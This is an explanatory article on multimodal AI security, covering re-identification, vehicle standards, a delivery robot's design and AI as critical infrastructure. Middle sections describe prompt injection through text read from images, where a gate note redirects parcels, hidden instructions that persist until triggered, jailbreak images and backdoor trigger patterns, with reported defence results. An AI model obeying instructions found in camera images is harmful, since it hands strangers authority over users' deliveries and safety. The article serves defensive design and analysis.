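A photograph can show where it was taken, even without a street name or location data in the file. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to recognise places from details such as vegetation, road markings and building styles. More than 40% of its guesses worldwide were within 25 km of the correct location. The model used four street-level pictures of each place, which is easier than working from one holiday photo, but newer models may well do better.

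A virtual-reality headset measures the position of the wearer's head and hands many times a second. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used such measurements from 55,541 people. After training on five minutes of data per person, their model identified the right person 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of movement and 73.20% from ten seconds. The headset needs this data to draw the scene correctly, so users can't simply turn off the tracking.

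Radio signals can identify people who carry no device. Wi-Fi devices regularly report how a router's signal reached them so that the router can aim it better. A person's body changes the signal's path in a characteristic way, and the reports aren't encrypted, so anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can record them. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) used these reports to recognise 197 participants with almost 100% accuracy. LiDAR and radar can also capture a person's build and way of walking, so a point cloud may identify someone even if it shows no faces.

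The headset and Wi-Fi studies matched people against their own earlier data. An attacker without such data might recognize that the same stranger has walked past twice, but not know who it is. Each recording stored with a name increases the risk of identification. The delivery company has its customers' names and addresses, so it should limit how long it keeps point clouds as well as pictures, even though incident investigators would like to keep both.

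### What the rules and standards require

Seven documents are particularly relevant to the language model, cameras and sensors of such a vehicle. In August, the software security foundation OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks on machine learning more broadly.

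Three standards come from the car industry. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) describes cybersecurity engineering. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a worn sign. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), adds guidance for AI.

The other two documents set legal requirements. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle type. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act sets rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems.

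| Document | Legal force | What it asks for | Attacks that cross modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | None | Defences against ten risks, with prompt injection first | Includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video |
| NIST taxonomy | None | Nothing specific; it supplies shared terms for attacks and defences | Treats the resilience of multimodal models as an open problem |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | A process for managing cybersecurity risk from first concept to scrapping | Leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer |
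| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | Approval of each vehicle type's cybersecurity | Mentions false satellite messages; leaves combined attacks to the manufacturer's risk assessment |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Control of hazards from a system's own limits and foreseeable misuse | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | An argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's AI is safe | Builds on standards for accidental failures |
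| Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity suited to the risk | Names poisoned data and adversarial examples, but not errors that pass between modalities |

Separate standards for safety and security can leave gaps in testing. If the delivery vehicle misses a stop sign because of rust, the case falls under the safety standard ISO 21448, but if a sticker caused the error, it falls under the security standard ISO/SAE 21434. The weakness in the detector may be the same, but a safety team could test rust and dirt while a security team tests the network connections, leaving stickers untested. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't fully solve this. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, but leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to other standards. It also states that AI changes too fast for detailed requirements.

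ISO/SAE 21434 isn't legally mandatory, but ISO says it is increasingly a de facto requirement. A manufacturer can follow its process carefully and still choose a weak defence, because the standard covers how to manage risks, not which technology to use.

UN Regulation 155 is more specific in places. Its Annex 5 lists 69 attack vectors or risks, according to *What is UN R155?*, a guide from the car security company VicOne. VicOne describes risks in servers, communication channels, updates and human error. The annex has caused a dispute over satellite positioning, because it could require cryptographic authentication against spoofed messages. In a proposal called *UN R155* (2022), SAE International, an association of engineers, asked regulators to clarify this. It argued again in *UN R155* (2023) that authentication may be a good solution, but that the annex shouldn't list it before it is widely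 deployed. Naming a technology makes a rule easy to test but can rule out designs that work equally well. In April, the UK's *UN R155* proposal (2026) suggested new descriptions of the threats, including spoofed messages and code injection, with matching countermeasures.

OWASP's list comes closest to covering an attack that moves from one modality to another. Invicti reports that the guide describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as increasingly practical and mostly undefended against. The list ranks excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more freedom to act than it needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection has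 led the list for three years running despite relatively few recorded cases, so the ranking reflects expert judgment more than a count of attacks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but only "where appropriate". It applies from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Its requirements will apply to vehicles approved for the road only if the EU writes them into the separate law that governs those vehicles. For systems that Article 15 covers, the European Commission's research service concluded that a developer may be able to compensate for a vulnerable model with protections elsewhere in the system, but that some systems using emerging AI technologies may not be able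 to comply (JRC, 2023).

None of this specifies what the delivery company's planner may do with a sentence read from a camera image, or how long a LiDAR scan remains usable after its matching image is captured. The manufacturer has to write those requirements itself.

### How trust passes from perception to planning

The camera captures the note on the garden gate that sends all parcels to number 12, and text-recognition software turns it into characters. The language model summarises the situation as "deliver to number 12" and passes this to the planner. The planner receives the destination in the same format as one from the customer, with nothing to show that it came from the note. Although every component has worked correctly, the note now has the same authority as a customer's instruction, which its writer never had.

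*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for when a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it independently. The paper describes 41 patterns of this kind, based mainly on tests of three commercial models and a small open one in August and September 2025. Models sometimes inferred a sensitive plan from indirect hints and wrote what looked like an implementation of it, without being explicitly asked for one. Instructions could also stay in a conversation until something harmless triggered them.

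In several settings, models that were better at working out a disguised meaning were also more likely to write such answers. Better comprehension may therefore make this weakness worse if safeguards don't improve with it. All of Schwarz's tests used text, so they don't measure how often a model follows written instructions in camera images.

Measurements can gain unwarranted trust in the same way. When Autoware's detector reported a phantom car in a mirror with 65% confidence, the score measured how much the points resembled a car, not how likely they were to be genuine. A planner that receives only "car, 10 metres ahead" has no information about whether one sensor or three detected it, or how old the data were. Software can easily pass this information along, but the planner also needs rules for using it.

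Schwarz recommends treating any converted content, such as text read from an image, as untrusted until the system reclassifies it. Each piece of content should carry a label stating its origin and permitted uses, and software should check the content before it changes a plan, calls a tool or enters memory. These measures are sensible, but no experiment has tested Countermind, the complete design that Schwarz proposes.

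### Changing the model or limiting the system

The delivery company could train its language model to distrust signs, or it could build the system so that signs can't change a destination. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compare 15 defences and conclude that limits at system level protect more consistently than changes to the model. They argue for this with a formula from radio engineering:

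C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

In the argument's analogy with radio, C, the most information a channel can carry, stands for an attacker's capacity to do harm. B, the channel's bandwidth, stands for the actions the system permits, and S/N, the ratio of signal to noise, stands for the strength of the attack relative to the model's resistance.

If S/N is 1,000, the logarithm is about 10. Halving S/N with a better-trained model lowers the logarithm to about 9, which reduces the capacity for harm by only 10%, while halving B always reduces that capacity by half. Halving B has this large an advantage only when the attacker is strong. If S/N is 0.1, halving it reduces the capacity for harm by 49%, almost as much as halving B.

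The paper's theorem proves only what follows from the formula. Nobody has shown that harm from an AI system follows this formula, and Sun and colleagues don't measure S/N for any attack. The most useful part of the argument holds without the formula. If the language model has no permission to open the parcel compartment, even a perfect attack on the model can't open the compartment.

The experiments support a more limited conclusion. This table shows how often four kinds of attack succeeded:

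| Attack | No defence | Cleaning or reading the image | Safety filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak images on MiniGPT-4, four strengths | 47.5–85% | 22.5–35% | 2.5–5% | 0–5% |
| Trigger patterns on LLaVA-1.5, three types | 15–96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Written requests in images, MiniGPT-4 | 64% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Written requests in images, GPT-4o | 32% | 24% | 8% | 14% |

In the first two rows, cleaning means JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, including much of the attacker's pattern. The filter in these rows is another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which blocks answers that look harmful. In the last two rows, the image defence extracts the written words, and the filter seems to be a safety instruction in the prompt.

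The filter did much better than compression against jailbreak images, but the two were equally good against trigger patterns. Adding text extraction to the filter seemed to make GPT-4o slightly worse, though the difference was only three answers out of 50. The first test used 40 requests, so 2.5% is a single success.

Sun and colleagues also tested defences against prompt injection, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort spam from ordinary text messages. The strongest attack succeeded 59% of the time without a defence. One system-level defence, a language model that looked for injected instructions, had one of the worst results in the test. It stopped every attack but wrongly flagged 69% of harmless messages, often because ordinary messages contain requests such as "please call me". Another system-level defence, a purpose-trained detector called DataSentinel, had the best result, catching every attack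 and wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless messages.

The paper summarises each defence with a coverage index, the share of attacks for which it meets a chosen threshold. The index can exaggerate small differences. For attacks on an image-matching model, JPEG compression alone scored 0.50, and compression with a grammar checker scored 1.00. The two defences never differed in accuracy by more than two percentage points, but compression alone fell just short of the threshold twice. Two of the published scores also don't match the data. One prompt injection detector is listed at 0.80 but meets the threshold for only one attack in five, which would be 0.20. A method for finding poisoned training data is listed at 1.00 but meets the threshold for only two of three attacks.

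A more basic problem is that the argument is for hard limits on what a system can do, but the experiments tested filters, which are models that an attacker can try to fool. Sun and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for the safety filter, which also blocks legal, financial and health advice and so probably rejects many legitimate answers. They used published attacks, not ones designed to get past the filter, and most of the models were old. The results are a good reason to check a model's output as well as its input, but the case for hard limits rests more on logic than on these measurements.

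### Least authority and separate parts

Least authority means each component gets only the permissions it needs for its job. Sun and colleagues suggest measuring these permissions by the entropy of the allowed actions, which is the number of bits needed to specify one action if all are equally likely. If a sign reader can send the planner any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, its permissions measure 20 × log₂ 50,000, or about 312 bits. If it can return only "entrance open", "entrance closed" or "unclear", they measure log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An attacker who controls the sign reader can still choose the worst of the three answers, so the designer should make sure none of them is dangerous.

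Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to the whole system. Perception, reasoning and movement run as separate parts, each with its own permissions and a narrow channel to the next. An attacker who takes over the model that reads signs doesn't automatically get access to the customer database or control of the steering. The separation makes the system somewhat less convenient, because the model can no longer look up whatever might help it. That seems acceptable for a delivery vehicle, which needs only a few kinds of information to do its job.

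Separate parts add protection only if they don't share a weakness. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two subsystems, each built to a lower standard, provided the two are independent. Kirchner and colleagues want to apply this principle to their multimodal transformer, but all its encoders feed a single network, so a fault in that network affects everything. Their example also merges the LiDAR data with the camera image before encoding, so the two sensors would be hard to count as independent under the standard's logic, even if their hardware is separate.

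Sun and colleagues also propose a last resort that irreversibly shuts down a system when estimated harm passes a threshold. The estimate is

harmful responses in the last K high-risk requests ÷ K.

With K = 50 and a threshold of 5%, the third harmful response would trigger the shutdown. The shutdown limits the damage when every other defence has failed, but it also lets anyone who can provoke three harmful responses disable the system permanently. A better version for the delivery vehicle would remove the language model's permissions but keep steering, braking and the separate collision sensor working, so that the vehicle can still reach a safe place.

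### A specification for the delivery vehicle

A useful requirement states a result and a test that could disprove it. The numbers below are examples for a vehicle with a top speed of 5 metres per second. A real operator would have to set its own numbers after analysing the risks of its routes.

1. **Language:** text that the vehicle reads from its surroundings never changes a destination, opens a compartment or sends a message. Testers replace the language model with a program that obeys every instruction it sees and show the vehicle 1,000 signs. A single forbidden action is a failure.
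2. **Vision:** when a pedestrian wears a printed pattern no larger than a sheet of A4 paper, the camera system detects them in time to stop in at least 99% of approaches. Testers know the detector and its defences and design the patterns to defeat them.
3. **Spatial sensing:** every position that the planner receives, for the vehicle or an obstacle, is within 1 metre of the true one or carries a warning. Testers shift, delay and replay the measurements.
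4. **Whole vehicle, safety:** false data from any one sensor never cause a collision. Testers take over each sensor's output in turn and look for the most dangerous data they can find.
5. **Whole vehicle, availability:** false data from any one sensor never keep the vehicle from continuing for more than ten minutes.

In the language test, testers assume that the model fails and check whether the surrounding software enforces the rule, so the result stays valid when the company installs a new model. They can't assume failure in the vision test, because the detector itself has to recognise the pedestrian. If 300 independent approaches produce no miss, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. They need many different shirt patterns, since 300 approaches with the same shirt mainly test that shirt. They also have to repeat the test whenever the detector changes.

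The limit of 1 metre applies to errors from late data as well as false data. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 1 metre in 0.2 seconds, so measurements older than that need a correction or a warning. For the satellite receiver, testers can start from a technical report by CEN (2020), the European standards committee. The report groups attacks on positioning in road transport into models and defines measures of how well a receiver withstands them.

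The safety and availability requirements for the whole vehicle conflict, because it could satisfy the first by never leaving the depot and the second by ignoring its sensors. To meet both, the vehicle could stop when any sensor reports an obstacle and alert a remote employee to check the scene. The employee's connection would also need protection, because someone who took it over could instruct the vehicle to drive on.

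Both requirements also assume that the attacker controls only one sensor. Researchers have already built objects that interfere with cameras, LiDAR and radar together, and a vehicle could pass all five tests and still hit such an object. Extending the safety requirement to cover attacks on any two sensors would partly address this, but the vehicle would then need a third sensor that can detect every dangerous obstacle on its own.

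## Why are these systems treated as critical infrastructure?

A failure that kept the delivery company's whole fleet in the depot would make some parcels late, but if a similar camera and model controlled the chemicals at a waterworks, a failure could leave a town without safe water. People who call AI critical infrastructure may mean that the operators of power grids, waterworks and railways use AI, or that AI is itself infrastructure, which the government should protect as it protects dams and hospitals. The first claim is true and makes the security of each such system more important. The second is disputed, and accepting the first doesn't require accepting it.

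### What designation brings

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, water and transport. The current list comes from a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, and a president can add a sector by issuing a new memorandum.

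In 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed four criteria for a sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarises them:

1. Its parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm.
3. Existing rules and institutions don't adequately manage its risks.
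4. It would benefit from closer coordination with the government.

A designated sector gets a lead federal agency and a place in the government's national risk planning. Its companies can also get help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence, often free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But ARI expects that designation would also require AI companies to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law. Designation alone wouldn't require data centres to meet a particular security standard, and ARI separately asks Congress to grant the power to set one.

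### AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical processes, such as power grids and water plants. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use a standard scheme, the Purdue model, to describe where AI appears in a plant:

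| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data or improve workflows |

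Language models typically work at the top two levels, using data exported from the plant. The agencies advise operators to send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. If an attacker then hides an instruction in a maintenance photograph, the model may write a false report, but it can't open a valve.

The agencies warn that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. They describe these models as drawing on multimodal data as well as language, so the warning also applies to a vision-language model used to read a pressure gauge and decide whether to shut down a boiler.

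A model could still advise the person who decides, but people check less carefully when an automated system gives them an answer, according to a review ARI cites of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military. An engineer who approves every recommendation has only nominal control, so CISA and its partners also recommend fixed safety limits and independent ways to check the AI's output, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or the engineer's own senses.

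They also want operators to plan for the AI system's failure. Operators should know when to return each plant to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. This works only if the staff can still run the plant by hand, a skill they may lose if they rely heavily on AI. All of this advice is voluntary.

NIST is preparing more detailed guidance. In April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure operators. The two-page concept note names goals, such as predictable behaviour and resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life, but doesn't yet set tests or thresholds.

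Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Operators can therefore install such systems for another 16 months before the high-risk duties, including the robustness requirements of Article 15, take effect.

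That delay matters if AI becomes harder to remove once a plant depends on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on December 3, that operators need to add protections now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and write that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also note that a failed AI model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility could cut off power or water.

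### Cameras and spatial sensors in infrastructure

Sheh and Stanley's examples include plant monitoring systems hardened against adversarial inputs, and robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor. The robots and vehicles also have redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Giving the delivery vehicle a separate collision sensor that its main model can't turn off follows the same principle.

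Inspection is a relatively safe use of computer vision because the equipment usually keeps working while someone checks the result. Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 insulators on a power line, 20 of which are cracked. A model that finds 90% of the cracks and wrongly flags 1% of the sound insulators will produce 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. An engineer can look at the 118 or so flagged photographs before sending anyone up a pylon. If the model switched off the line at each alarm, it would cause about 100 needless interruptions.

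If engineers used to inspect every insulator and now inspect only the flagged ones, nobody will notice the two missed cracks until the next inspection. An attacker who can hide a defect from the model might exploit this, although someone with access to a power line has simpler ways to damage it.

In transport, a camera system that adjusts traffic lights to the number of waiting cars affects everyone at the junction within seconds. A separate controller can prevent the most dangerous error, which is showing green in two conflicting directions. An attacker who fools the camera could then still cause congestion, but not conflicting green lights. The camera system could fall under the EU's road traffic category if it serves as a safety component, whereas a camera that only counts cars for a planning department probably would not.

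### The argument for an AI sector

ARI argues that the AI industry already meets CISA's criteria for critical infrastructure and that the president should designate it as such. Its proposed sector includes the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers. ARI bases its argument on dependence, concentration and cascading failure.

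ARI lists uses of AI across government, defence, finance and energy as evidence that these sectors depend on it. The value of federal contracts related to AI rose by almost 150% in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use doesn't show that people would be unable to work without AI. An office that uses a language model to summarise reports every day might be able to go a week without it by having staff read the reports themselves. Switching the AI off and measuring which services slow down or stop would provide better evidence.

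A stronger argument for treating these systems as critical infrastructure is that many products use models from the same few companies. NIST warns that reliance on the same model can lead to failures in many places at once. Suppose ten water utilities each need an AI model that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they use ten models that fail independently, the chance that three or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 9,000. If they all use the same model, all ten lose it on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but when all ten fail at once, no utility has a working system and can lend engineers to a neighbour.

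A shared tool can also spread an attack. In July 2025, someone inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The incident is good evidence that one compromised tool can reach many organisations, though it doesn't show how many of them run critical infrastructure.

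In a cascading failure, a fault in one system causes faults in others. AI data centres need electricity, water and communications, while grid operators increasingly use AI to predict demand and detect problems. Pendleton and colleagues stress that the two depend on each other. Most AI data centres have backup power for only a short time, according to ARI, and even a data centre with power can't serve customers if its fibre connections fail.

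Data centres can also disturb the grid by suddenly using less power. If a region uses 20,000 megawatts and data centres using 2,000 of them switch to backup power at once, the power stations will be producing 11% more than the remaining customers need. If the stations can't reduce their output quickly enough, protective equipment may disconnect some of them, which could turn the surplus into a shortage.

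Mutual dependence is worst when each system needs the other in order to start. If a grid operator needs an AI model to restore power after a blackout, and the model runs in a data centre that has no power, neither the grid nor the model can restart. The operator can avoid this by keeping a recovery procedure that works without the model, or by running a small model on a computer with its own generator.

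Some of ARI's other evidence is less relevant to essential services. For example, ARI notes that losing 0.1% of the data packets between computers can stall a model's training. That would delay the developer's next model but wouldn't interrupt people using the current one.

### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, using drones, according to CyberScoop. ARI reports that Iranian state media said the attack had targeted "the enemy's technological infrastructure". CyberScoop also describes Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries that disrupted internet services.

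These attacks show that governments at war consider data centres worth attacking. They are weaker evidence for making AI a separate sector, because cloud data centres also host banks, shops and government records, and ARI doesn't say how much of the disruption affected AI. A US designation would do little to protect a data centre in another country from a drone. It could help more with planning for the loss of a data centre, for example by identifying which hospitals or utilities depend on it and where else their software could run.

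In September 2024, the UK government added data centres to its critical national infrastructure, which gives them a dedicated government team and priority access to the security agencies. The decision covers the photographs, patient records and AI models that data centres hold, but doesn't make an AI company critical just because it develops models.

### The position in the United States

AI was still not a designated critical infrastructure sector on November 20, 2026, when Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups had spent months pushing for the designation. Data centres also had no designation of their own in June, when the American Security Project published *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). The think tank complained that this left no federal agency responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre.

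In GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, describes AI as something that infrastructure produces rather than as critical infrastructure itself. He says that the data centres and communications networks behind it are "probably critical". He wants CISA to focus on the systems whose loss would do the most harm instead of on whole industries. CyberScoop (2026) reports that he plans to tell operators more specifically which assets to protect.

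### Do existing sectors already cover AI?

Andersen's approach would protect a data centre that serves several hospitals without treating every AI company as critical. It also resembles the government's reasoning in 2024, when NSM-22 left out two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Senior officials said that space was already part of too many sectors to make sense as a separate one, and that the risks of the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. AI is also part of many sectors, so one could make the same argument against ARI.

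ARI replies that federal agencies already regulated the main uses of space, whereas no comparable authority oversees AI. It also argues that AI has distinctive weaknesses, such as poisoned training data, stolen model parameters and one compromised model that affects everything built on it. ARI's point about authority is reasonable for large developers, though American Security Project notes that state and sector rules already set higher security standards for many safety-critical AI systems. The weaknesses ARI lists don't all require a separate sector for AI. A water regulator can require a waterworks to test its AI for adversarial inputs, but it can't easily inspect a model developer that supplies many other industries.

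As a compromise, the government may already be able to add a few model developers to the information technology sector without defining the boundaries of AI. In July, the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils in which companies and the government discuss threats. Matt Hayden, a former department official, told CyberScoop that the system lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Hayden expects the government to cover at least the most advanced models one day, in a new sector or an existing one. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official and co-author of *Load-Bearing*, also expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually.

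### Who would be in charge?

ARI wants CISA to lead the sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, argues that CISA already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect several at once. Hayden predicts a fight between agencies because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. He recalls that the attempt to create a space sector stalled partly because every agency had to agree on who would lead it.

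CISA also has fewer people to do the work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. CISA's acting director has since told employees it plans to hire more than 300 people. If designation gave CISA new responsibilities without more staff, the agency would have less time for water and energy companies, which may need its free services more than wealthy AI developers do. Supporters of designation could argue that the new responsibilities would help CISA get the staff it needs.

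The value of designating a system as critical infrastructure also depends on whether companies and the government share information. For nearly two decades they shared it through a council, CIPAC, whose rules let companies discuss weaknesses in private. After the government abolished CIPAC in March 2025, some industries became more cautious, and the oil and gas industry stopped sharing some information, according to the think tank FDD (2026). CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, also exempts key meetings from public transparency laws, CyberScoop reports, but it lacks CIPAC's protections against liability, according to Smart Cities Dive. A company that fears a lawsuit may still withhold information about a compromised model.

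Kolasky points out that the existing 16 sectors work very differently, so adding a seventeenth guarantees little. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation, calls US critical infrastructure policy unfit for regulating AI, partly because its boundaries are unclear and its scope is vast. This criticism applies less to ARI's main request, which is for coordination rather than regulation, than to the enforceable security standards it also wants for AI infrastructure.

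Some coordination doesn't require a critical infrastructure designation. In February, CyberScoop reported on CISA's plans for an AI information-sharing centre. If the centre attracts the main developers and the companies that depend on them, the government could see how much coordination helps before deciding whether to designate a new sector.

### Subsidy and surveillance

Critics also worry about who would benefit from designation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes public investment in AI infrastructure as at best a hedge and at worst a subsidy for AI companies' risky bets. This criticism is about public money in general, and designation doesn't automatically provide any. But ARI wants the lead agency to coordinate financing, faster permits and emergency powers over production to help build AI infrastructure, so the concern has some basis.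 A government could avoid much of this problem by offering security services to the whole sector and deciding on construction funding separately.

Boguslaw's main concern is surveillance. Designation as critical infrastructure would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about US citizens, and his sources say it would largely serve to increase monitoring of people who criticise AI. In an August article, Boguslaw (2026) describes private intelligence companies that already sell reports on opponents of data centres. One of them, RANE Network, sent a product offering to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

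In its report, ARI asks intelligence agencies to assess risks to the sector and share their findings with companies as far as the law allows. The report doesn't propose monitoring critics. The predictions about surveillance are hard to assess because they come from unnamed sources. If the relevant meetings are closed to the public, the assurance that surveillance won't happen is hard to assess too. Congress could reduce the risk by prohibiting the councils from sharing information about lawful protest and by having an independent inspector check their records. Companies could still share the technical details of an attack.

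### What stops, and how soon can someone replace it?

Multimodal systems as a group don't fit CISA's first criterion, because a parcel robot, a photo assistant and a camera at a power station have no common function. It makes more sense to ask of each system what stops if it fails and how soon something else can do the job. In simplified form, the time people go without a service is

time to notice the failure + time to switch to a replacement − time that reserves last,

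or zero if the result is negative.

An AI system can become critical when the people who could take over from it leave. Suppose a camera-based model controls the filters at a waterworks, and the town's reservoir holds enough treated water for 24 hours. If the staff notice a failure after an hour and need five more to take over by hand, the town doesn't run out of water. If the experienced operators have left and their replacements need three days to take over, the town has no water for 49 hours, even though the model and the reservoir are the same.

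Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that employers or governments may stop training people for many essential jobs if they assume that permanent automation is close. This could leave too few people to do the work when it is needed. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene.

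An attack can also make a failure take longer to notice. Staff quickly notice a blank screen, but a camera system that reports dirty water as clean may look normal for days. By then the reservoir may also be contaminated and useless as a reserve. A waterworks therefore needs a separate chemical sensor even if its staff can take over within minutes.

The table answers the same questions about several systems. The answers are rough judgments based on the assumption that people can still do the work without AI.

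| System | What stops if it fails | What can replace it, and how soon | Is it critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery fleet | One company's deliveries | Human drivers or a competitor, within days | No, unless it carries urgent medicine |
| Driverless taxis | Rides | Other cars and public transport, almost at once | Not while these have room for the passengers |
| Drones that inspect power lines | New inspections, but not the electricity | Human inspectors, within weeks | Not during a short failure |
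| Cameras that control traffic lights | Adjustment to traffic | Fixed timings, within seconds if the fallback works | Only if there is no safe fallback |
| Camera-based control of a waterworks | Treatment of a town's water | Trained staff, within hours | Yes, if staff can't take over before the reserves run out |
| Satellite positioning | Navigation and timing for many industries at once | Other sensors and clocks, but only for a limited time | Yes |
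| A large data centre | Everything that can't move elsewhere | Another data centre within minutes, or a new one after years | Yes, if it hosts essential services without a backup |

When Waymo suspended freeway rides in November, passengers lost a convenient service but could still take other cars. The service would become critical infrastructure if a city closed its bus routes because driverless taxis had become cheaper. A faulty update could then leave people without a way to reach work or a hospital, even if it caused no accidents.

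Satellite positioning is the clearest example of critical infrastructure, although it isn't AI. Ships and aircraft navigate with it, and phone networks and power grids use its signals to synchronise their equipment. In 2024, the government declined to make space systems a separate sector. A system can therefore be critical without having its own sector. Not every company within a sector is critical, either.

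Whether a language or vision-language model shared by many operators is critical infrastructure depends on how each operator uses it. A utility that uses it to write reports can wait for an outage to end. A utility that uses it to help schedule repairs may be able to switch to another company's model within a day, but only if it has already tested that model with its own cameras and data. Otherwise, testing could take months. The second model also needs to run in a different data centre, because a power failure or drone attack at a shared one would stop both.

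Operators can measure how much they depend on the AI by switching it off on a quiet day, with experienced staff ready to step in, and recording which operations stop and how long the staff take to restore them. They would have to repeat the test every year, because the people who remember how to do the work without AI will eventually retire.
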